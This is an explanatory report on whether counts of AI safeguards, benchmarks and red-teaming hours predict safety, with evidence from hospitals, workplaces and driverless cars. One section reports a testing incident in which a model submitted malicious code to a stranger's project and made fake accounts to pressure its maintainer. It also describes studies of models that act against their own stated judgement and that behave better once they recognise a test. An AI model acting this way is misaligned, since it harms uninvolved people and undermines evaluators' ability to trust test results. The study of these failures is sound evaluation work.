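With 60 tests and r = 0.5, the effective number is 60 ÷ 30.5, or about 2. If a single test is typically off by 10 points, the average of 60 independent tests is off by about 1.3 points, but the average of these 60 is off by 7.1. The average of only ten of them would be off by 7.4. However many tests are run, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. If r were 0.1, the effective number for the same 60 tests would be about 9.

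The r in the formula is the correlation between the tests' errors, which nobody can observe without knowing how safe each model is. Researchers instead measure how similarly two tests score a group of models. Similar scores may mean that both tests measure safety well, or that both favour models with more general knowledge. So a published correlation between two benchmarks can't be used directly as r.

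The formula also describes only how precise an average is, not whether the tests measure the right thing. If all 60 tests check whether a chatbot knows the law on poisons, their average will measure its legal knowledge precisely, but even 600 more tests of the same kind won't show whether it would help a poisoner.

An average may also be the wrong summary. A model that passes 59 politeness tests and fails one on nerve agents has a 98% pass rate. The best reason to run many tests is to cover many threats, and a developer that does so should report each result separately.

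### Safety tests that track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether well-known safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from a model's general ability. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

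| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
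| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A combined score that captures 71% of the variation in 12 capability tests correlates at roughly 0.84 with a typical test. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore behaved almost like two more capability tests. A developer could have raised its scores on both by training a larger model, without any work on safety. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse, for example by flattering users more.

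Small choices in scoring can change which group a benchmark falls into. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues scored calibration with two standard formulas on the same set of questions. One, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the other had a correlation of 0.20.

A high TruthfulQA score still has value despite these findings, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. The problem arises when a developer cites the score as evidence that its safety work succeeded, or counts ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench as three separate signs of safety. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test with random scores would have a low correlation too.

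The models in the study also ranged from very small to fairly large by the standards of 2024. Almost anything that improves with size will correlate strongly with capability across such a range. The same benchmarks might correlate less strongly with capability among today's leading models, which are closer in ability.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure the same thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks by reviewing 445 articles from leading conferences. They warn that weak links between a test's tasks and the concept can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and policies, and they offer a checklist for benchmark designers.

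One way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same concept agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and compared the resulting model rankings. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

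Tests that disagree are not repeating each other, but their results are harder to combine. If two tests of "bias" rank models in unrelated ways, a developer with 60 tests can pass one and fail the other, and it is hard to say what the average of the two means. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. Bias may be several different things, in which case a developer should say which one it tested.

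A benchmark's scoring format influenced the rankings more than its subject did. Benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI judge, tended to agree more than benchmarks that shared a subject. A developer that runs ten tests on ten subjects, all graded by the same kind of AI judge, could therefore be partly measuring its model's ability to produce answers that such judges score highly.

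Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a widely used test of bias, seems to be mislabelled. It includes questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong when the passage says only that they go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ had more in common with results on reasoning tests than with results on other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report for recent commercial models, so their evaluation suites may contain no good test of bias.

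*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation. One factor was strictness. Models that did well on three tests of harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging those four scores would hide this trade-off.

The evidence is less clear for AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks and did not infer any common safety factor. Its main comparison across benchmarks covered 18 models, too few to estimate any single correlation well.

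A suite can also become less informative without anyone changing it. *BenchScope* (2026) treats the number of independent signals in a benchmark as dependent on which models are tested. Once nearly every model gets nearly full marks, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one.

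A developer can check its own tests for overlap. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, proposes correlating one test's ranking of the models with each other test's ranking, then averaging the correlations. A high average suggests that the test adds little. Reading the test's questions before dropping it is still worthwhile, because two tests that rank today's models similarly may give different results for the next one.

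Repeating an existing test may be more useful than adding a new one if the existing scores are uncertain. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks in their database each had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

### A parallel from software testing

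Software engineers have long argued over a similar measure called code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Some companies set targets for it. In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes studied whether coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will detect. They drew many random sets of tests from the existing tests of several large Java programs, planted small faults in the programs, and counted how many of the faults each set detected.

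Sets of tests with higher coverage, meaning they ran more of the code, caught more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. One reason is that a test can run a line of code without checking whether the result is right. An AI evaluation can fail in the same way if it includes questions about biological weapons but nobody has decided which score would be dangerous.

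In this study, the number of tests was informative, which is some evidence in favour of counts. But that evidence depends on where the tests came from. The researchers drew them from collections that programmers had written to check different parts of a program. Adding near-copies of existing tests would have made a set larger without catching new faults.

In 2020 Yiqun Chen and colleagues, including Holmes, disputed the comparison at fixed size. They argued that size shouldn't be held constant as a separate factor, because a programmer who wants higher coverage normally has to write more tests. Comparing only test sets of equal size therefore removes part of what coverage does in practice. The dispute affects how much credit coverage deserves as a target, but coverage can still be used as Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended, to find code that no test runs. A list of evaluations can reveal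 similar gaps, for example that a developer has no test of manipulation.

### When a model's answers and actions differ

Many safety tests consist of questions about what is right or what the model would do. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) led to a direct comparison between a model's answers to such questions and its actions. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to its model Claude Mythos 5.

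In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated characters.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model's earlier work gets too long to keep in full, so the model continues from a summary of it. They took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it about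 the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

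Mythos 5 could have scored excellently for judgement on a suite of direct questions, and adding more questions would have made the score more precise without revealing the attacks. Ren and colleagues found a related difference in 2024, as scores on the test of moral knowledge in their study correlated with capability but scores on the tests of conduct did not. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they can't confirm this without more information about Anthropic's training. Their scenarios were all hacking exercises with Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so the attack rates don't describe the finished products.

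### Tests that a model recognises

The researchers next built 100 simulated hacking exercises. They gave each of eight models a permitted target and measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Among three newer Claude models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

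The fall from 60% to almost nothing may overstate the improvement, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in real use.

More tests don't solve this problem, because a model's ability to recognise tests biases all the results in the same direction. Suppose a model would attack in 8% of real tasks but never attacks when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Its measured attack rate will be 0.8%. A developer that runs 60 such tests 100 times each will see about 48 attacks in 6,000 runs and get a precise estimate that is a tenth of the true rate.

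By the same arithmetic, test recognition could explain the whole difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 only if Opus 5 recognised about 98% of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of them. That condition is hard to meet, so some of the improvement may well be real. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

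A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects that the test setting is simulated. Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could be harmed, its 32% attack rate may overestimate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the attacks still went beyond its instructions. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the setting is simulated, because Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated in July.

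When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's attack rate was zero, but it might rise with fewer obstacles. A table of pass marks would have left out these reasons and shown GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 as equals.

### A small suite that measures behaviour

A small suite of evaluations can still measure what a system does. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index built from five evaluations. Four, CyberSecEval-AA, FORTRESS-AA, OR-Bench-AA and Iris Safety-AA, come from public tests. Artificial Analysis created the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model keeps refusing when a user tries common tricks.

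The Index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. Refusals of harmful requests carry more weight because the harms are severe.

Two of the source benchmarks were well suited to this purpose. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 prompts in which experts try to get dangerous help, each with its own scoring guide. According to Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, each prompt also has a harmless counterpart. OR-Bench tests for false refusals, and Desai and colleagues found that its rankings fitted that label far better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The Index uses its own versions of both benchmarks, so this evidence may not fully apply to it.

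A single combined score can hide a large difference between systems. Suppose a score gives refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones. One model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers every harmless one. Both score 90, but the second lets through three times as many harmful requests. Readers who care about weapons need separate figures for how often a model lets harmful requests through and how often it refuses harmless ones.

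The test conditions also differ between models. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the companies' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without a separate safety filter. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined person could get from each model, since that person could leave the filter off a downloaded one. A business that runs an open model behind a good filter should expect fewer harmful answers than the Index suggests.

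The firm deliberately began with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, child abuse and weapons capable of mass casualties. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because much depends on context. It plans to add some of these later, along with malicious use of tools by AI agents. For now, a high score would not show whether a model might act as Mythos 5 did in July, when it attacked a stranger although the testers had asked only for a hidden piece of data on a simulated network.

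## In which other fields have safeguard counts predicted outcomes?

AI developers can report many safeguards, but there are few records of harm to compare them with. Hospitals, insurers and road-safety agencies have kept such records for decades. Researchers have used these records to check whether organisations with more safeguards had fewer deaths, data breaches, injuries or crashes. Some counts predicted these outcomes well, and others not at all.

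### Hospitals that scored their own practices

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit coalition of large American companies that buy health care, surveys hospitals about safety and publishes the results. In 2004 it added a section on safe practices, in which hospitals report on their own structures and processes. Leapfrog divided the hospitals into quarters by score, so a patient could easily assume that a hospital in the top quarter was safer than one in the bottom.

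Leslie Kernisan and colleagues tested this assumption using the 2006 survey. Medical Xpress' *Higher hospital safety rating not associated with lower risk of in-hospital death* (2009) reports that they found 155 of the 1,075 participating hospitals in a national database, which recorded about 1.8 million stays and 37,033 deaths at those hospitals. They adjusted the death rates for differences between patients and between hospitals. The adjusted rate was 1.97% in the lowest-scoring quarter of hospitals, 2.04% and 1.96% in the middle two, and 2.00% in the highest.

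Overall mortality is not a sensitive measure of whether safety practices work. Most people who die in hospital die of the illness that brought them there, so a practice that prevents rare errors could save lives and barely change the death rate. Kernisan and colleagues warned against concluding that the practices don't matter. They thought the problem might be that hospitals reported on themselves.

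*Association Between Leapfrog Safe Practices Score and Hospital Mortality in Major Surgery* (Qian, Lustik and colleagues, 2011) analysed about 46,400 patients who had heart bypasses, hip replacements or repairs to the main artery in the abdomen. The odds ratio for death was 1.000, with a 95% interval of 0.999 to 1.001, so hospitals with higher scores had no fewer deaths. The ratio appears to describe a difference of one point in the score. Over 100 points, the same interval would run from about 10% lower odds of death to 10% higher, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

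Self-reported scores did not predict catheter infections either, though these are closer to what safe practices are meant to prevent. Researchers compared the 2013 scores of 1,089 hospitals with their rates of two such infections and found no link for any of the practices. One practice was associated with slightly lower odds of a financial penalty from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, but a single link among many comparisons could easily be chance. On all but one of the measures, more than half of the hospitals had given themselves full marks, so the scores did little to distinguish good hospitals from bad ones.

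Hospitals also had a reason to report high scores, because Leapfrog used them in its public letter grades. Shawna Smith, who led the research on the 2013 scores, says in the University of Michigan's *Honesty may not be the best policy for hospital safety grades* that the grading method penalised hospitals for reporting anything less than perfection.

AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital safety scores* (2015), from a US government website on patient safety, summarises an editorial that compared the letter grades with Medicare records. The few hospitals with a D or F had worse outcomes, including more deaths, while those with an A, B or C hardly differed from one another. But the grades combine self-reported practices with Medicare's own measures, so the self-reports may have contributed little to this result.

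### Testing whether prescribing software works

Leapfrog also asks whether doctors order drugs through a computer, which can warn them about an allergy or a dangerous dose. There is good evidence that this software prevents harm. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled the results of earlier studies and found about half as many preventable drug injuries with computers as with paper. Most of the studies compared hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may account for part of the difference.

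Having electronic health record software was still a poor guide to safety. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* cites a 2012 report in which the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, found that the spread of electronic records had not yet brought the expected gains in drug safety. Qian and colleagues found no link between computerised ordering and deaths after surgery.

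One reason is that hospitals set up their software very differently. Leapfrog offers a test in which staff enter orders, some of them dangerous, for invented patients and record whether the software warns them. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* reports results for 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018. The average score was 67%, but scores ranged from 30% to 97%, even though all the hospitals had prescribing software. The systems scored 98% on allergies but only 31% on drugs unsuitable for a patient's age.

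Scores on this test did predict drug injuries. Researchers compared the scores of five community hospitals with the records of 1,000 adult patients admitted between 2008 and 2010. Each five-point increase in a hospital's score was associated with 43% fewer preventable drug injuries (95% interval 12% to 63%), or about four fewer per 100 admissions.

This is a much better result than self-reported practices achieved, but it comes from only five hospitals, and those with higher scores may have been better run in other ways. When the researchers also counted errors that could have caused injury but didn't, they found no clear link with the scores. Software that warns too often can also score high, even though doctors who see too many warnings start to ignore them. A test that includes only dangerous orders would miss this problem, which is similar to an AI filter blocking harmless requests.

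### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The best-known evidence for a list of safeguards comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports results for a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in countries ranging from Tanzania to the United States. The surgical team goes through the checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% among 3,955 treated afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

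The researchers also recorded six safety steps, including whether the team gave antibiotics at the right time and counted the sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But improvement on this measure was not closely related to improvement in outcomes, as three of the hospitals show.

| Hospital | Patients who received all six steps | Patients with complications |
|---|---|---|
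| Site 1 | 94.1% before, 94.2% after | 11.6% before, 7.0% after |
| Site 4 | 67.1% before, 63.7% after | 7.5% before, 5.5% after |
| Site 5 | 0% before, 0% after | 21.4% before, 5.5% after |

Site 5 improved the most, although no patient there received all six steps in either period. Correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Earlier trials had shown that antibiotics given in time prevent such infections, so this one step probably accounts for most of the hospital's improvement.

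Site 1 is harder to explain, because its staff were already doing nearly everything the researchers measured. The team briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often they happened. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study. The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Haynes and colleagues chose not to randomize operating rooms because staff in rooms without the checklist would have picked up the new habits.

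A much larger study found no clear benefit. In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to publicly report their use of surgical checklists. David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could be due to chance. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

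The results for deaths conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's hospitals had a low death rate to begin with, and the 95% interval includes a 20% reduction in the odds of death. At the four hospitals in high-income countries in the earlier study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be due to chance. But complications at those four hospitals fell by nearly a third, and the Ontario result rules out an effect of that size.

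The difference may lie in how the hospitals introduced the checklist. Each of the eight pilot hospitals had a local leader, training, and information about its own weaknesses, while Ontario required its hospitals to report their checklist use. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. The study could not test this because nobody had observed the operations. In a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, published by Arvid Haugen and colleagues in 2015, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, which supports the view that checklists can work.

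### Security tools and data breaches

Corey Angst and colleagues found a similar gap between having a safeguard and using it in the computer security of American hospitals. In a 2017 paper, they matched records on more than 5,000 hospitals with 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Having more security technology did not directly reduce breaches, contrary to what they had expected.

They explained this by dividing hospitals into substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, and symbolic adopters, which buy it mainly to satisfy regulators or look respectable. Security spending helped prevent breaches among the substantive adopters, although the benefits took time to appear, and did less among the symbolic adopters.

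The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from a statistical model, without observing staff at work. In the model, smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters. Those hospitals may have had more breaches for other reasons, such as a shortage of security staff. A hospital that buys better monitoring may also report more breaches because it detects more of them.

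Insurers can also check whether safeguards predict incidents, because they ask customers about their security and later see their claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaires with claims data. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off functions they didn't need, were 5.6 times less likely to have an incident than companies that did not. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were only 1.4 times less likely to have one, and Marsh stressed that it works well only if a company applies it to all remote and administrator access. A count of controls would have given hardening and multi-factor authentication the same weight.

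The British government promotes a certificate called Cyber Essentials, which covers five basic controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. It reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference probably arises because businesses that seek a certificate are more careful in other ways too, so certifying a careless business would probably cut its claims by less than 92%.

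Insurers lose money when they misjudge a customer, so they have a better reason than most raters to find out which controls work. But they want customers to adopt controls that reduce payouts, whether or not those controls prevent harm to anyone else, and brokers sell advice on the controls they recommend. Claims data leave out uninsured losses and incidents too small to claim for. Customers have a reason to exaggerate in the questionnaires, though they risk losing coverage if they do. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a customer's policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication.

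### Certificates for safe workplaces

Workplace safety certificates provide stronger evidence in favour of counts. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, it required processes and procedures but set no maximum number of injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data for individual workplaces. They estimate that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

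Safer workplaces were also more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated its effect. The researchers therefore matched each certified workplace with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to get a certificate, then compared how injury rates changed in the two groups. Suppose both groups start with 5 injuries per 100 workers, and the rate falls to 4.5 in the uncertified group and 3.6 in the certified one. The certified group would presumably also have reached 4.5 without certification, so the estimated effect is a 20% reduction, from 4.5 to 3.6.

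The method can still give a wrong result if a certified workplace changed in some other way at the same time, for instance by hiring a better manager. A company choosing a supplier doesn't much need to know whether certification made workplaces safer or safer workplaces obtained certification, because the certificate indicates lower risk either way. The cause matters much more to a regulator deciding whether to make certification compulsory. If every workplace had to be certified, the certificate would no longer pick out the safer ones, and the remaining effect would be 20% at most.

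Other research on the standard is mixed. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety performance at 211 certified American manufacturers improved after certification, with larger gains in more complex operations. Researchers who examined six Iranian companies, three of them certified, found an improvement in only one of the three and no lower injury rate overall, though six companies are too few for a firm conclusion. Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, writes that the findings of Viswanathan and colleagues apply to safety management systems "across the board", but the researchers themselves call their results only promising evidence for ISO 45001, the newer standard based on OHSAS 18001.

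South Africa's five-star safety rating was closer to a literal count of safeguards. Auditors scored factories on about 300 components, including how neatly staff stacked goods. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, surveyed 399 rated manufacturers about the years 1997 to 1999 and received 234 usable replies. These companies reported 107 permanently disabling injuries, compared with 419 expected at the national manufacturing rate. They reported 29 deaths, compared with about 38 expected, a difference that could be due to chance.

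Stars also depended on a company's recent rate of injuries that caused lost working time, so the rating was not purely a count of safeguards, and some of its ability to predict injuries may have come from that injury rate. An elite award above five stars was even more closely tied to the outcome, because a company that had a death could not qualify. Companies with this award had no deaths, when about six would have been expected. The remaining companies had 29 deaths, when about 32 would have been expected.

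The relation between stars and injuries was also uneven. Companies with three stars or fewer had 10.0 permanently disabling injuries per 10,000 workers per year, those with four had 3.8 and those with five had 4.6. Hedlund calls the stars a "sound although imperfect" predictor. The companies supplied the injury figures themselves, and those with few stars were less likely to reply.

Hedlund also found signs that some companies deceived the auditors. One safety officer hid the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse, because auditors asked only about the previous 365 days. Companies that thought they could hide a sensitive problem from auditors tended to have worse attitudes to safety, but their ratings were not clearly lower.

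Earlier researchers had found no link between star ratings and accidents in South African gold mines. Hedlund points out that most of those mines already had four or five stars, so the ratings varied little and a link would have been hard to detect.

An average reduction can also hide terrible individual cases. In 2012 a fire at a textile factory in Karachi killed at least 262 workers. The emergency exits were locked and the windows had bars. Three weeks earlier the factory had received SA8000, a respected certificate that is supposed to cover health and safety.

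### Miles, crashes and disengagements

Companies testing automated cars in California had to report "disengagements", when the automated system gave up control or the test driver took over. Journalists and the companies themselves often used these figures for rankings. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reports were never suitable for that. Companies tested different vehicles on different roads, and the reports left out tests on private roads, in simulation and outside the state. A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble also produces more disengagements than a reckless one.

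Crash counts are more obviously connected to safety, but they have problems too. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. According to Lin and colleagues, several reports can describe the same crash, early reports may be incomplete, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. The data also lack a measure of exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for a crash.

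Suppose company A has 10 crashes in a million miles and company B has 100 crashes in 50 million miles. B has ten times as many crashes but only a fifth of A's crash rate, with 2 per million miles against 10. Even this comparison may be unfair if A drives in crowded city centres and B on motorways. A better method is to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads:

relative crash rate = observed crashes / (miles driven × human crash rate on similar roads)

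Suppose company A has 10 crashes in 1 million miles and company B has 100 in 50 million. If human drivers have 12 crashes per million miles on A's roads and 1.5 on B's, the expected numbers are 12 for A and 75 for B. A's relative rate is 10/12, or 0.83, and B's is 100/75, or 1.33. A is therefore safer than human drivers on the same roads and B is more dangerous, although B has far fewer crashes per mile. A new company could have a relative rate of zero because it has driven only 500 miles, so the uncertainty also has to be reported.

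In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, by the same calculation used earlier for red-teaming hours without a bypass. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

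Showing that automated cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles of driving. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and cars 20% safer would cause about 96. A count of 96 typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so a difference of 24 is only just large enough to detect reliably. Far fewer miles would be enough if the improvement were much greater or the outcome measured were more common than death.

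Studies of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, have used both of these advantages. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates with human benchmarks, first over 7.14 million miles and later over 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. They adjusted the benchmarks for the places where Waymo drives. In the larger study, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

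These results are impressive and far more informative than the number of miles or crashes alone. They don't yet establish much about deaths, because human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance. They also apply only to the kinds of roads and weather the cars drove in. Waymo's staff carried out the studies, and the human benchmark has to allow for minor crashes that people never report.

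Lin and colleagues write that the company has the mileage and logs needed for a good comparison but also has an interest in the result. They recommend publishing the definitions and methods and allowing independent replication, rather than excluding companies from the research.

### The conditions under which counts were informative

The measures that predicted outcomes differed from those that didn't in how well people had checked them and how directly they related to the harm.

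| Measure | Who checked it | Connection to the harm measured | Did it predict the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' self-reported practices | Mostly the hospitals | Loose for deaths, closer for infections | No |
| Prescribing software under test | Staff, using simulated orders | Close | Yes, across five hospitals |
| Checklist in eight pilot hospitals | Trained data collectors and surgical teams | Close for some items | Adoption went with fewer deaths and complications |
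| Checklist in Ontario | The hospitals | Close for some items | No clear effect |
| Amount of hospital security technology | Nobody checked daily use | Close if staff used it | Not by itself |
| OHSAS 18001 certificate | Outside auditors | Broad, through management | Yes, on average |

Verified implementation seems to be the most important condition, although the studies differ in too many ways to prove it. AI systems only partly meet it. The UK AI Security Institute and private firms have tested some leading models by attacking them directly, which is closer to the prescribing test than to a hospital questionnaire. But they have tested few of the systems on the market, and developers also change their safeguards after a test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

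Knowing that a safeguard prevents harm helps to show which safeguards deserve the most weight, as timely antibiotics did in surgery. Tests show clearly that AI filters block requests. It is much less certain that blocking requests reduces attacks, poisonings or suicides, because people can use other models or sources. A written policy has an even less direct link to harm, although the OHSAS result is a reason not to dismiss management procedures altogether.

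Developers have **a denominator** because they know how many conversations and agent tasks their systems handle. OpenAI has published estimated violation rates per 100,000 conversation turns. Outsiders usually can't calculate such rates, and they know even less about how often people attempt serious misuse, such as getting help with a weapon. A developer with twice as many reported incidents may have twice as many users, or be better at finding incidents.

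**Little reward for inflating the count** is the condition that AI developers meet least well. A long list of safeguards can help win customers and reassure regulators, and buyers can rarely check it. One remedy comes from insurance, where a customer that lies about its controls may lose its cover. Another is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, which made audit reports more accurate in an Indian trial.

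Harm also has to be common enough for researchers to compare organisations. They could detect a 20% fall in workplace injuries because many people get hurt at work. The same method could work for frequent AI failures, such as bad answers to users in distress or agents that delete files without permission. Developers would need to define those failures in the same way and report them along with the number of conversations or tasks in which they could have occurred. The method can't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because every developer would have a record of zero, however many filters it had.

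## How are counts inflated, and why do they reassure even when they are honest?

A company that attracts customers by advertising more safeguards has a reason to lengthen its list, whether or not the additions do anything. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of problem in 1975, when he observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control something. He was writing about British officials who had hoped to manage the money supply by using its past relationship with interest rates. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later, stronger form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

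Campbell's law, stated by the American psychologist Donald Campbell in 1976, holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. If a rating agency rewards AI developers for red-teaming hours, the hours may become a worse guide to safety, as Goodhart's law predicts. Safety itself also suffers if a developer keeps its testers logging hours when they should be helping to fix what they found, which is the kind of distortion Campbell described.

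How much information a count loses depends on which companies inflate it most. Suppose three companies have 2, 5 and 8 working safeguards. If each adds five useless ones, they report 7, 10 and 13, and the ranking is still correct. If they instead add 8, 5 and 2 respectively, all three report 10 and the count no longer distinguishes them. The second pattern seems more likely, because the weakest company has the most to gain from inflating its count.

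### Six ways to raise a count

The hypothetical chatbot developer has 12 policies, 5 filters, 4,000 hours of red-teaming and 60 evaluations. It could raise all four numbers without making the chatbot any safer. Only some of the methods below have well-documented cases.

1. Splitting one safeguard into several. The developer could describe its weapons filter as a chemical filter, a biological filter and a nuclear filter. It would then have seven filters instead of five, with exactly the same joint miss rate. Meta's list of Instagram safety tools came close to this by including two announcements, three years apart, of limits on adults messaging teenagers. But the list was a record of announcements, so Meta may not have been trying to raise the number.
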